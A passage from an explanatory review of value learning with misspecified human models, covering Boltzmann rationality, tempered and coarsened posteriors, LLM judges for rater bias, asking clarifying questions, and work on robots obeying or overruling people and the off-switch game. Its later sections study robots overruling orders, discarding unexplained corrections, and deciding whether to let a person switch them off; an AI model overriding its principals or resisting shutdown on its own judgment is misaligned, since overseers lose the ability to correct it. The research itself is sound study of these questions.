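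Drivers also respond to each other, so a model that ignores this will often seem to fail. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) infer both how rational the person is and how much the person and the robot influence each other. On real traffic data, their safety monitor was less conservative than traditional methods. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) use low confidence to detect when a user steering a robot wants to do a task the robot doesn't know.

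The method has also become much faster. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) infer β and a person's goal together on a graphics processor. They simulate 8,192 copies of the person, each with a goal and a β drawn from the robot's current beliefs, and count where the copies end up. This produced about 125 predictions a second for one person. With five people and 21 possible goals, it produced 11 a second, and the robot moved among the people at an average of 0.7 metres a second.

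In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the robot became too cautious around several people because its predictions of their movements filled most of the free space. They fixed this by ruling out fast movements for anyone who was standing still. They also reset the robot's beliefs about a person's goal and β to even odds whenever that person left a goal, which is a more abrupt form of forgetting. The robot still had some near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and people's behavior. People also changed course to avoid the robot, which the model did not allow for. The experiments show that the method can run in real time among several people, but they don't show how much inferring β improved safety, because the robot was never run with a fixed β for comparison.

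### What a low β cannot identify

A low β shows that the learner's assumptions, taken together, explain a person's behaviour badly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show whether the reward space lacks something or the Boltzmann model is wrong about how people choose. If someone keeps carrying a cup along an inefficient path, they may care about something the robot has no feature for, or they may be repeating a habit. Adding features would help in the first case, but in the second the learner might use them to fit the habit and mistake it for a preference. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) makes the related criticism that Bobu and colleagues' method assumes Boltzmann choice without testing whether it describes how people make corrections.

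A high β does not prove that the model is good either, as Ghosal and colleagues' simulations of short-sighted people showed. A low β means near-random choice, so a wrong model can yield a higher β just by predicting better than chance. Bobu and colleagues consider a related problem perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. The more reward functions a learner can consider, the more likely it is that a wrong one explains the data well, and the learner then mistakes a missing feature for slight noise. They expect that only a larger and more varied set of inputs would expose the error. An unrestricted reward function is the extreme case. It can fit almost any behaviour in a single environment, so β would measure little more than how varied the person's choices are.

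The hundred lunches show how much information a single β can lose. With r fixed at +1 or −1, the 50 salads and 50 doughnuts fit best at β = 0, which makes them about 160,000 times more probable than β = 1 does with either sign. Someone who didn't care what they ate and happened to order 50 of each would give exactly the same result. This is unavoidable because the constraint on r rules out r = 0, leaving β = 0 as the only way to represent indifference. Comparing morning orders with counter orders would easily tell the two people apart, but β depends only on the totals.

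Forgetting can hide the problem in a different way. Fisac and colleagues note that the reward parameters, like β, can change over time in the model. If the person ordered in the morning for 50 days and then at the counter for 50 days, a learner using this kind of model would first become fairly confident that they prefer salad. Its confidence would drop for a few days after the switch, and then it would become just as confident that they prefer doughnuts. It would treat the change of setting as a change of taste, and after those few days β would not indicate a problem.

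## Learning less from data when the model is suspect

A failed predictive check or a low β shows that a learner's human model is wrong, but often not how to repair it. Until somebody finds a better model, the learner can keep the one it has and draw weaker conclusions from each choice. Statisticians have developed several methods for this. These methods work well when the model is wrong about *how much* each choice reveals, but much less well when it is wrong about *what* the choices reveal, which is the greater danger for a value learner.

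### Why more data make a wrong learner certain

Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with each other. After n choices, the odds between two reward functions have changed by a factor of roughly exp(n × d), where d is the difference between their KL divergences from the person's real choice probabilities. In the lunch example, the divergence is 0.22 per order smaller for r = 0 than for r = +1.39. That difference produces the factor of five billion after 100 orders, and another 100 orders in the same proportions would square it. Because the calculation uses only the difference, the odds can become this extreme even when both reward functions predict the person's choices badly.

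Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. He also found that the posterior may never converge if several hypotheses tie for the smallest divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a similar concentration result for much larger models.

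*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) analyses a case where two hypotheses are equally wrong, with numbers that match the lunch example. Suppose the learner considers only r = +1.39, which predicts 80% salads, and r = −1.39, which predicts 20%, when the true share is 50%. Each salad multiplies the odds in favour of r = +1.39 by 4 and each doughnut divides them by 4, so 55 salads and 45 doughnuts would make the learner favour r = +1.39 by about a million to one. After enough further orders, it could be just as sure of r = −1.39. The swings stop if the learner can also consider every value in between, because it then settles on r = 0.

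The width of the posterior can be wrong too. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews a later theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart. As the sample grows, the posterior under a wrong model still approaches a bell curve centred on the best-fitting value, but its width no longer matches how much the estimate would vary from one dataset to the next. A 95% interval may then contain even the best-fitting value, let alone the right one, much less than 95% of the time.

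### Tempering the posterior

A tempered posterior, also called a power or fractional posterior, raises the likelihood to a power η, known as the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(r \mid \text{choices}) \;\propto\; P(r) \times \prod_i P(\text{choice}_i \mid r)^{\eta}$$

At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data and keeps its prior. If an ordinary learner multiplies its odds by 2.7 for each salad, a learner with η = 0.5 multiplies them by the square root of that, about 1.65, so two salads count as much as one does for the ordinary learner. In general, n choices count as much as ηn choices would at η = 1.

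Sometimes this correction is exactly right. If the 100 lunches represent only 20 weekly decisions, as in the earlier example of repeated choices, setting η to 0.2 makes each decision count once and gives the correct standard error of 0.45. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) gives a similar case. If a model of normally distributed measurements assumes too small a variance, setting η to the assumed variance divided by the true variance removes the error.

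The original problem with the lunches is different, because the learner has ignored an influence on the choices. With a flat prior, tempering has these effects on the pooled estimate:

| η | Orders' worth of evidence | Estimate of r | Standard error | 95% interval | How much more probable r = 0 is than r = +1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0.20 | ±0.39 | 5 billion times |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 0.28 | ±0.55 | 70,000 times |
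| 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 0.45 | ±0.88 | 87 times |
| 0.08 | 8 | 0 | 0.71 | ±1.39 | 6 times |

The standard error is 0.2/√η, so η has to fall to about 0.08 before the interval reaches the values estimated separately from the morning and counter orders. At that point the learner has lost 92% of its evidence, and its best guess is still that the person is indifferent. A system that simply maximises the person's expected reward would treat the two dishes as equal at every η in the table. The extra uncertainty is useful only if the system responds to it, for example by asking the person.

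A single η also applies to everything the learner infers. Suppose the learner also records what the person drinks, and the person chooses a drink every day but chooses lunch only once a week. The right η is then 0.2 for the evidence about lunch and 1 for the evidence about drinks. Jewson notes that one learning rate cannot, in general, correct the spread for all parameters, and describes methods that adjust each direction in parameter space separately.

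### Choosing η with SafeBayes

Someone has to choose η. Grünwald and van Ommen propose an algorithm called SafeBayes, which chooses it from the data in four steps:

1. List some candidate values. In their main experiment they used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each candidate, go through the choices in order. Before each one, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier choices.
3. Imagine drawing a single hypothesis at random from that posterior and using it to predict the next choice. The loss is −ln of the probability it gave to what the person actually chose, averaged over all possible draws.
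4. Add up the losses and keep the candidate with the smallest total, or the largest such candidate if there is a tie.

In symbols, the algorithm minimises

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P_\eta(r \mid \text{earlier choices})}\big[-\ln P(\text{choice}_i \mid r)\big]$$

They tested SafeBayes on regression, which means predicting a number y from a number x. For each data point they tossed a fair coin. On heads, x was random between −1 and 1 and y was random noise around 0. On tails, x and y were both 0. The right prediction is therefore a flat line at y = 0. The model could represent this line, along with polynomials up to degree 50, and its only false assumption was that the noise was equally large everywhere. With 100 data points, an ordinary Bayesian learner gave high probability to complicated polynomials and predicted a curve that swung well away from zero. SafeBayes chose η near 0.4 and predicted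 very well.

In another version, 50 separate quantities could have affected y but only four did. The ordinary learner's squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis until it had about 100 data points. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 quantities than with 50. SafeBayes again chose η near 0.4 on most runs and avoided the problem. When the noise really was equal everywhere, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than ordinary updating.

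The extra points at zero cause problems even though they lie exactly on the right line, because a Bayesian learner predicts with an average over many hypotheses. In this experiment, the average of many wrong polynomials was very confident near x = 0, where half of the data lay, so it had a lower loss than even the best single hypothesis in the model. If the model and prior had been right, a margin this large would have had a probability below e⁻³⁰.

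This also explains the unusual third step, which scores a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. Scoring the averaged prediction instead would reward the confidence that caused the problem and leave η close to 1. Grünwald and van Ommen tried this, and it did not help. A randomly drawn hypothesis doesn't benefit from averaging, so its score shows whether the posterior is spread over hypotheses that predict badly by themselves.

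### Why SafeBayes would not help at lunch

Averaging cannot produce this effect in the lunch example. The average of a 30% forecast and a 70% forecast is 50%, which some value of r already predicts. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification benign when averaging the hypotheses gets no closer to the truth than the best single hypothesis does. Ordinary updating then usually finds the best hypothesis.

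Suppose morning and counter orders arrive in random order. They look like tosses of a fair coin to a learner that ignores the setting, and r = 0 predicts them as well as any constant forecast. Lowering η would only make the learner draw worse values of r. After 50 evenly split orders, the SafeBayes loss for the next one is 0.70 at η = 1 and 0.83 at η = 0.08, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. SafeBayes would therefore choose η = 1 and leave the learner as sure as before that the person is indifferent.

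This isn't a fault in SafeBayes, whose theorem guarantees only that the learner will find the best-fitting hypothesis. The lunch learner has already found it. Grünwald and van Ommen say that if a hypothesis can fit well and still be bad for the task, a more radical step is needed, such as designing a new model. Value learning is often such a task, since the hypothesis that best fits a person's choices can be wrong about what they want.

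Ordinary predictions contain even less information about η. If the learner sees only the 50 morning orders and has a flat prior, it predicts that the next order will be a salad with probability exactly 80% whatever η is, because tempering changes the spread of the posterior but not the average forecast. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result that applies very widely. Once a dataset is moderately large, all values of η within a fixed range lead to almost the same predictions, whether or not the model is right.

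Choosing η by predictive accuracy is therefore an ill-defined problem. When McLatchie and colleagues tried it on small simulated datasets using cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit, the selected η was mostly either zero or infinity. They also point out that a tempered posterior will give the wrong probabilities if the best-fitting hypothesis does. They agree that tempering can improve predictions in small samples. This is consistent with the regression results, where tempering helped most before the ordinary learner had enough data to recover.

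### Other ways of choosing η

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three methods that set η without trying to improve predictions. Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker's method sets η so that the learner gains as much information from the real data as it would expect to gain if its model were right. Simon Lyddon and colleagues match the spread of the posterior to the variation in estimates from randomly reweighted copies of the data. Martin's own method, developed with Nicholas Syring, resamples the original data to create new datasets and adjusts η until the 95% intervals computed from them contain the original estimate 95% of the time.

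The table shows two of their harder tests, each with 400 data points. In the first, the noise depended on one of the predictors, but the model assumed it was constant. In the second, patients reported whether a treatment had helped, and the learner estimated the size of improvement at which they were equally likely to say yes or no. The learner assumed that the probability of a yes followed a logistic curve, as in the two-option Boltzmann formula, but the real curve had a different shape. "Coverage" is how often a 95% interval contained the right answer.

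| Method | η, wrong noise | Coverage, wrong noise | η, wrong curve | Coverage, wrong curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | 0.78 | 84% | 0.89 | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.89 | 81% | 1.00 | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 1.25 | 69% | 0.95 | 24% |
| Syring and Martin | 0.53 | 95% | 0.82 | 24% |

With the wrong noise, the estimates were still centred in the right place, so the learner only needed a wider posterior, and Syring and Martin's method found the right width. Every method failed with the wrong curve because the estimates were centred in the wrong place, and more data made this worse. With 100 patients, coverage was still between 73% and 75%, because the intervals were wide enough to include the right answer by accident.

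Wu and Martin then dropped the logistic curve and replaced the log-likelihood with a count of how many patients each candidate threshold misclassified. With 400 patients, Syring and Martin's method now achieved 96% coverage, although the intervals were nearly three times as long. SafeBayes reached only 62%. Coverage improved because the count did not depend on the wrong curve. A value learner cannot easily copy this, because the count requires data that include each patient's correct classification, and nobody observes how far an inferred reward is from the truth.

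At lunch, all three rival methods would leave η at about 1, for the same reason that White's test detects no problem there. If the learner ignores the setting, the orders vary exactly as much as its model predicts, so 0.2 is an accurate standard error for the best-fitting r. Resampling the morning and counter orders separately would make the estimate vary less than the model predicts, and Syring and Martin's method would then raise η to about 1.6. These methods measure how precisely the data determine the best-fitting value, so they cannot detect that it is the wrong value to estimate.

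Changing how the learner scores its hypotheses would not help much either. Jewson reviews methods that replace the log-likelihood with a score that limits the influence of surprising data. These methods protect a learner from a few wild choices, such as a slip on an obvious comparison. But many of these scores are "proper", meaning a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. When half the orders are salads, a learner that ignores the setting arrives at r = 0 under every proper score.

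### Coarsening

A fixed η only delays false certainty. With 10,000 lunches in the same proportions, a learner with η = 0.08 would have a standard error of 0.07 and would again be sure that the person was indifferent. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) avoids this by making η fall as the data grow.

They imagine that the model describes some ideal data correctly and that the recorded data are a slightly distorted version. An ordinary learner treats the recorded data as if they were the ideal data. A coarsened posterior assumes only that the two are close, as measured by KL divergence. Since nobody knows exactly how close, the maximum distance gets a probability distribution of its own, with an average of 1/α. The result is approximately a tempered posterior with

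$$\eta = \frac{1}{1 + n/\alpha}$$

When n is much smaller than α, η is close to 1 and the learner behaves normally. As n grows, the data count as ηn choices, a number that never exceeds α.

Miller and Dunson illustrate this with an experiment that should succeed half the time. Small mistakes in the laboratory raise the success rate to 51%. With enough trials, an ordinary Bayesian becomes certain that the true rate is not 50%. A coarsened posterior with α = 1,250 allows for distortions of about two percentage points, and it continues to favour 50% however many trials there are. The same posterior correctly rejects 50% if the success rate is 56%, which is beyond the tolerance.

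They also simulated data from two groups whose shapes differed slightly from what the model assumed. An ordinary learner that had to infer the number of groups found more and more of them as the data grew, using the extra groups to compensate for the mismatch in shape. The coarsened posterior stayed at two groups. Similarly, a value learner that can add features to its reward function may, with enough data, add features that only describe the person's habits.

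For the lunches, α = 8.7 gives η = 0.08 after 100 orders and 0.0009 after 10,000. The standard error only falls from 0.71 to 0.68, so the learner never becomes sure that the person is indifferent. But by Miller and Dunson's rule, that α allows for a distortion of about 24 percentage points in the share of salads. Anyone who has reason to expect a distortion that large probably has some idea of its cause, and would do better to model that cause. If there is no distortion, the learner stays needlessly uncertain, which Miller and Dunson call the main disadvantage of their method.

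*Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (Lai et al., 2026) adds that finding a suitable tolerance can mean running a slow simulation dozens of times, and that coarsening has no formal guarantee of giving the right answer. In the paper's experiments, coarsening was robust in many situations but failed in some simple ones.

### Why lowering β is different

Lowering β can have the same effect as tempering, since it also makes people look noisier. The two are identical for a learner that considers only r = +1 and r = −1: halving either β or η reduces the factor for each salad from 2.7 to 1.65. They differ when r can be any size, because the learner can then make up for a smaller β with a larger r.

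The 50 counter orders, 10 of them salads, show the difference. The right-hand column of the table uses a bell-shaped prior instead of the flat one, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, which makes very strong preferences unlikely before any orders are seen.

| Setting | Estimate of r, flat prior | Estimate of r, bell-shaped prior |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1, η = 1 | −1.39 ± 0.35 | −1.24 ± 0.32 |
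| β = 0.5 | −2.77 ± 0.71 | −1.92 ± 0.53 |
| β = 0.1 | −13.9 ± 3.5 | −1.33 ± 0.94 |
| η = 0.5 | −1.39 ± 0.50 | −1.13 ± 0.42 |
| η = 0.1 | −1.39 ± 1.12 | −0.68 ± 0.69 |

With a flat prior, halving β doubles both the estimate and the standard error. The estimate is still 3.9 standard errors from zero, so the learner is just as sure as before that the person prefers doughnuts, but now estimates the preference to be twice as strong. This inference is valid, because someone that careless who still chose doughnuts 80% of the time must like them very much. Halving η instead leaves the estimate unchanged and widens the interval, which is what a cautious learner needs.

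A prior that limits the size of r changes this, but only gradually. Halving β still moves the estimate away from zero, from −1.24 to −1.92, and hardly reduces the learner's certainty about which dish the person prefers. At β = 0.1 the data would need an r that the prior considers absurd, so the prior finally wins and the learner becomes unsure. Tempering pulls the estimate towards zero from the start. Developers who lower β to make a learner more careful should therefore check how their prior, or whatever else limits the size of the rewards, responds. (A fixed reward size is also what lets an inferred β serve as an alarm.)

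Lowering β for only *some* choices works better, because the others still constrain r. If a learner with a flat prior uses β = 1 for the morning orders and β = 0.1 for the counter orders, its estimate from all 100 lunches is +1.19. Swapping the two values changes the estimate to −1.19. Unlike a single η for all the orders, this method gives the learner a definite preference, but that preference depends entirely on which orders someone decided to distrust.

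### Letting a language model decide which choices to distrust

Horter and colleagues give that decision to a language model, the judge. For each comparison used to train a reward model, the judge estimates the probability D that the rater's preference reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality parameter for that comparison is then

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic curve, θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. In the reward model's training loss, β multiplies the difference between the two scores, as in the Boltzmann formula, so it is not a power η. In practice the difference is small here, because the curve is so steep. On their larger dataset, with k = 30 and θ = 0.4, a D of 0.3 gives β = 0.95 and a D of 0.5 gives β = 0.05. The method therefore comes close to deleting the comparisons that the judge considers biased.

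They used two sets of questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring, in which a first impression counts for too much. BRU has 205 questions, 21 of which they kept for testing, and CogBias has about 29,000. Each question had one unbiased and one biased answer, and the simulated raters preferred the biased one three times out of four. After training the reward model, they used it to train a language model and counted how often the language model gave the unbiased answer.

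| How they trained the language model | Unbiased answers, BRU | Unbiased answers, CogBias |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on these preferences | About 41% | 42% |
| β = 1 for every comparison | About 10% | 2% |
| β set by the judge | 49% | 68% |

Ordinary training taught the model to give the answer that most of the simulated raters preferred, and other fixed values of β did no better. When the judge set β, the model did better than it had before training, although BRU has only 21 test questions, so the improvement there could easily be chance. On CogBias the method still worked when five out of six preferences were biased, with 54% of the model's answers unbiased. It also worked with a second language model and did not significantly change scores on a general test of truthfulness.

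The results depend heavily on how well the judge detects each bias. For the 21 CogBias biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four that it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. For each bias, the researchers also checked the judge against 20 examples with known answers and reversed its scores where it was consistently wrong. Without this correction, a consistently wrong judge would have strengthened the bias.

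Horter and colleagues also added random errors to the judge's scores, lowering its accuracy from 83% to 57%. The average benefit to β when the judge was right remained larger than the average damage when it was wrong, but the ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12. They calculated this from the values of β alone and did not train new models with the noisier scores, so the result is weak evidence that a poor judge would be good enough.

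On BRU, they also tried lowering β for every comparison on a question likely to provoke bias, whichever answer the rater had preferred. Only 9% of the resulting answers were unbiased, no better than with ordinary training. This is to be expected, since weakening all the preferences on a question equally leaves the biased majority in place. The method works when the judge's assessment takes into account which answer the rater chose, and that assessment then largely replaces the raters' majority.

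This is acceptable for questions like the Linda problem, which have a correct answer that a good judge can work out. Horter and colleagues recognise that overruling people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and they defend doing so only for biases that psychologists have studied for a long time. The lunches are a harder case because ordering a doughnut at the counter is not a mistake in reasoning. A judge that saw only the order would have to decide for itself whether the person had given in to temptation or simply wanted a doughnut.

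## What the system should do once it doubts its model

A learner with a failed predictive check, a low β or a tempered posterior still has to choose what to do next. Most of its options have drawbacks even if the human model turns out to be right.

| Response | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and ask | The person's time | The answer has the same bias as the choices |
| Discard the input | Whatever the input would have taught | The input was a correction the system needed |
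| Weight goals by model confidence | Very little | A wrong goal happens to fit the behaviour well |
| Plan for bad cases | Good opportunities that look risky | The true reward function is not among the cases |
| Widen the set of human models | More data and computation | Several models fit equally well and recommend different actions |
| Defer to the person | The chance to correct their mistakes | The person's orders are systematically biased |

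### What an answer is worth

Suppose the system has to serve one lunch and can first ask the person which dish is better for them. The interruption costs 0.1, on the same scale as r. A true answer lets the system serve the better dish every time, so its value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(r, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[r], 0)$$

The first term is the value the system expects if it gets the answer, and the second is the value it expects without the answer, both relative to serving a doughnut. If the system's belief is a bell curve centred on 0, this comes to about 0.4 times the standard error.

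| What the learner believes about r | Value of a true answer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior, 0 ± 0.20 | 0.08 | Serves either dish |
| Tempered posterior with η = 0.08, 0 ± 0.71 | 0.28 | Asks |
| Either +1.39 or −1.39, equally likely | 0.69 | Asks |

If the person values salad at +1.39, a system that picks a dish at random loses 0.69 on average, so the ordinary learner underestimates the answer's value almost ninefold. Tempering corrects the learner's decision but not its estimate of r. The exact η hardly matters here, because the learner asks at any η below about 0.64. Even the ordinary learner would ask if the answer held for two lunches. After 10,000 orders in the same proportions, though, it would ask only if the answer held for at least 13 lunches.

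All of this assumes that the answer is true. The third learner can't tell temptation at the counter from guilt in the morning because both explain the orders equally well. If the person answers questions the same way they order, both explanations predict "salad" 80% of the time in the morning and 20% of the time at the counter, so the answer can't distinguish them. A system that assumed the answer was true would usually conclude that salad is better if it asked in the morning, and that doughnuts are better if it asked at the counter.

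A better question is one for which the two explanations predict different answers. After the person has eaten a doughnut, the system could ask whether they regret it. With the response rates assumed earlier (60% express regret if they prefer salad, 10% if they prefer doughnuts), the answer is worth 0.35 to the torn learner. That figure is only as reliable as the assumed rates.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes REVOIR, a language-model assistant that uses this calculation. It estimates how much an answer would improve the result and compares asking with acting immediately. REVOIR completed more tasks than the alternatives and matched users' preferences better, while asking fewer questions. The alternatives included an assistant specially trained to ask clarifying questions and one that chose whichever question would most reduce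 its uncertainty. The second approach can waste questions, because some uncertainty doesn't affect what the assistant should do.

REVOIR also allows for corrections after the fact. If the person at lunch could swap a wrong dish and lose only 0.15, the torn learner would expect to lose only 0.075 by guessing, so it should serve a dish and let them swap it. But this works only if the person notices the mistake and objects, which somebody giving in to temptation may not do.

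*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that evaluating questions one at a time can understate their value, because an answer that is not useful by itself may lead to a useful second question. It also describes how to train assistants to stay within the amount of effort a user chooses to spend. These assistants are unsure what the user meant, but an assistant with a wrong human model may not ask at all, because it estimates the value of an answer from the narrow posterior that model produces.

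### Acting on low confidence

An alarm based on β avoids that problem, because β can be low even when the posterior over rewards is narrow. Bobu and colleagues suggest three ways for a robot to use it. First, if the most probable β is below a threshold under every reward function the robot considers, it can stop and ask. They recommend this for shared tasks, such as carrying an object together. But the threshold does not depend on the stakes, so the robot may interrupt somebody even when the same action is best under every plausible reward function.

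One suggestion is that a robot that works close to a person and receives occasional corrections may discard any correction it cannot explain and carry on. In experiments, this kind of caution kept the robot from learning false things. But if a person pushes the arm away from a child and the robot has no feature for children, the push will look meaningless, and a robot that discards it will return to its original path. So even when the robot does not use a correction as evidence about the reward, it should still treat it as an instruction for the moment.

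The third suggestion is to choose the plan with the lowest expected value of β × cost, which gives more weight to goals that explain the person's behaviour well. If two goals are equally probable and one has β = 2 and the other β = 0.5, the first gets 80% of the weight. This method takes little extra computation, and the system doesn't need to ask the person anything. It fails when a wrong goal explains the behaviour well. For example, when people moved a cup away from their bodies, the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop.

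### Planning for bad cases

Since maximising expected reward ignores uncertainty, a cautious system has to consider how badly each plan could go. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to reward functions that an engineer has written by hand. In its example, an engineer tests a robot on maps with dirt, grass and a target, and never thinks of lava. The written reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that follows the function exactly may drive straight through the lava.

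Their robot instead treats the written function as evidence about what the engineer wants. The likelihood is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[w \cdot \phi \mid \tilde w]\big)$$

where w̃ is the written set of weights, w is a candidate for the true set, and φ counts the terrain the robot crosses on the training maps when it follows w̃. β here measures how good the engineer is at writing reward functions. The training maps had no lava, so they cannot reveal the true weight on lava, and the posterior stays wide there. The robot then draws several reward functions from the posterior and picks the path whose worst score among them is highest.

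On test maps with 5% lava, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward function literally. It still avoided lava when it had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no lava sensor. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot was misled when the classifier mistook lava for the target. The labels made it harder for the cautious robot to infer a reward function that matched the training behaviour and to work out how uncertain that inference was. The cautious robot was more reliable when it took the worst case separately for each step, because no single sampled reward function then had to be pessimistic about every terrain.

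Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would steer around an unexpected pot of gold. The method also needs a reference point. At lunch, the torn learner knows only the difference in value between the dishes. If it sets the value of a doughnut to 0, the worst case for salad is −1.39, so it serves the doughnut. If it sets the value of salad to 0, it serves the salad. Planning for the worst case therefore picks whichever dish is the reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best test results when the reference was the average of what the robot encountered in training, probably because the test maps were similar.

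The posterior also has to give the worst case enough probability for the system to plan for it. The pooled lunch learner gives almost no probability to either +1.39 or −1.39, so it would prepare for differences of about 0.4 at most. Inverse reward design likewise assumes that the engineer's errors are random, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors for later work.

### Considering more human models

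The pooled learner becomes the torn learner when it considers temptation and guilt as well as random error. It is no longer confident in a wrong belief, but it can't learn from more orders which explanation is right. A wider set of models therefore works best when combined with one of the other responses. If salad is the best choice under every model that fits, the system can serve salad without knowing which model is right. Otherwise, it can ask or be cautious.

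Even a learner with the right human model can remain unsure of a person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses actions that are best for more than one goal. Suppose a perfectly rational person takes a door that is the only good route to the kitchen and one of two equally good routes to the garden. If the learner began with even odds, it can now be only two-thirds sure that the person is going to the kitchen. Each goal added to the set of possible goals makes it more likely that one action will be best for several of them.

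Some doubts cannot be represented in the learner's set of hypotheses. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that uncertainty about which utility function a person has is different from uncertainty about whether they have one. If some of a person's values cannot be compared, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, then no utility function represents them all, and adding more candidate reward functions will not solve the problem.

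### Obeying or overruling

A system that doubts its model could defer to people, but people also make mistakes, and a system that has observed many of their choices can sometimes correct them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this in a game with many rounds. In each round, a person who knows the reward function orders one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The person follows the Boltzmann model. The robot's advantage is the average extra reward it earns compared with always obeying.

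"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best robot acts on the average reward function in its posterior and that, if its model is right, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. Obeying is always one of its options, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better. It can do better because it learns from all the orders so far, and random errors in separate orders tend to cancel. After enough orders, the robot obeys only when the order is the best action. If the person makes more errors, the robot eventually gains more but takes longer to learn. If the person never errs, the best robot always obeys.

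The proof depends on the robot having the right model. Milli and colleagues simulated robots that chose among 10 actions using the maximum likelihood estimate of the reward function. The true reward had 10 features, and their values for each action changed at random every round. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features still did better than if they had always obeyed, and they obeyed more often than robots with exactly the right features. Robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. An order reflects everything the person knows about the current options, including features missing from the robot's model, and a robot that overrules the order ignores that information.

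The lunch example shows the same effect. The table gives the share of days the person gets the dish that is better for them if they keep ordering as before and the system may overrule the order.

| What is better for the person | Follow every order | Infer a single r | Infer r for each setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad in the morning, a doughnut at the counter | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Salad every day | 50% | 50% | 50% |

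In the first row, the missing feature is the setting. A learner that includes it does better than a system that follows orders, and one that leaves it out does much worse. In the second row, the person gives in to temptation at the counter, and following orders is no better than acting on the pooled learner's guess. Adding the setting as a feature doesn't help, because the learner then treats the temptation as a preference. So deferring protects people from a system that doesn't know what they care about, but not from their own systematic mistakes.

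A wrong β does less harm. Milli and colleagues prove that it never changes the actions of a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, though it can change the actions of a robot that uses a prior.

### A test based on the first order

Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to notice missing features. With only one order to explain, the maximum likelihood estimate makes the ordered action the best one, so the robot obeys unless no weighting of its features makes that action best. Suppose there are two features, and three actions have the values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights can explain an order to take the second action, because either the first or the third is always at least as good. Such orders should be rare if the robot has the right features.

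The test works as follows:

1. Obey the first ten orders, whatever they are.
2. Take each of these orders separately, as if it were the first, and find the reward function that best explains it.
3. Count how often the robot would have obeyed under that reward function.
4. If the share is close to 1, start acting on the inferred reward. Otherwise, keep obeying for good.

In simulation, robots that used this test did better than robots without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The drawbacks are that the robot must obey for ten rounds and that, after a false alarm, it never corrects anybody.

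The test is weak when the robot has nearly as many features as options. With ten actions whose features vary independently, a robot that knows nine features can always find weights that make any one action the best. It therefore cannot tell that a tenth feature is missing, although in these simulations it would eventually lose only about 5% of the reward. With two dishes the test is useless because each order is the best choice for some r, so the pooled lunch learner would pass it.

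### Letting the person switch it off

Obeying an order to stop is a special case of deferring. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off. The plan is worth U to the person, and having the robot off is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure of U.

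If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting. The calculation is the same as for the lunch question, with U in place of r.

People make mistakes, however, and this changes the result. Suppose the plan is worth either +1 or −1, and the person judges it correctly 80% of the time. A robot that is 90% sure that the plan is good expects 0.8 from acting and 0.7 from waiting, so it acts. If it is only 70% sure, it expects 0.4 from acting and 0.5 from waiting, so it waits. In this example, the robot defers only if the person is more likely to be right than it is. For a bell-shaped belief with mean μ and standard deviation s, the advantage of waiting is

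$$\Delta = s^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \, P(\text{override})$$

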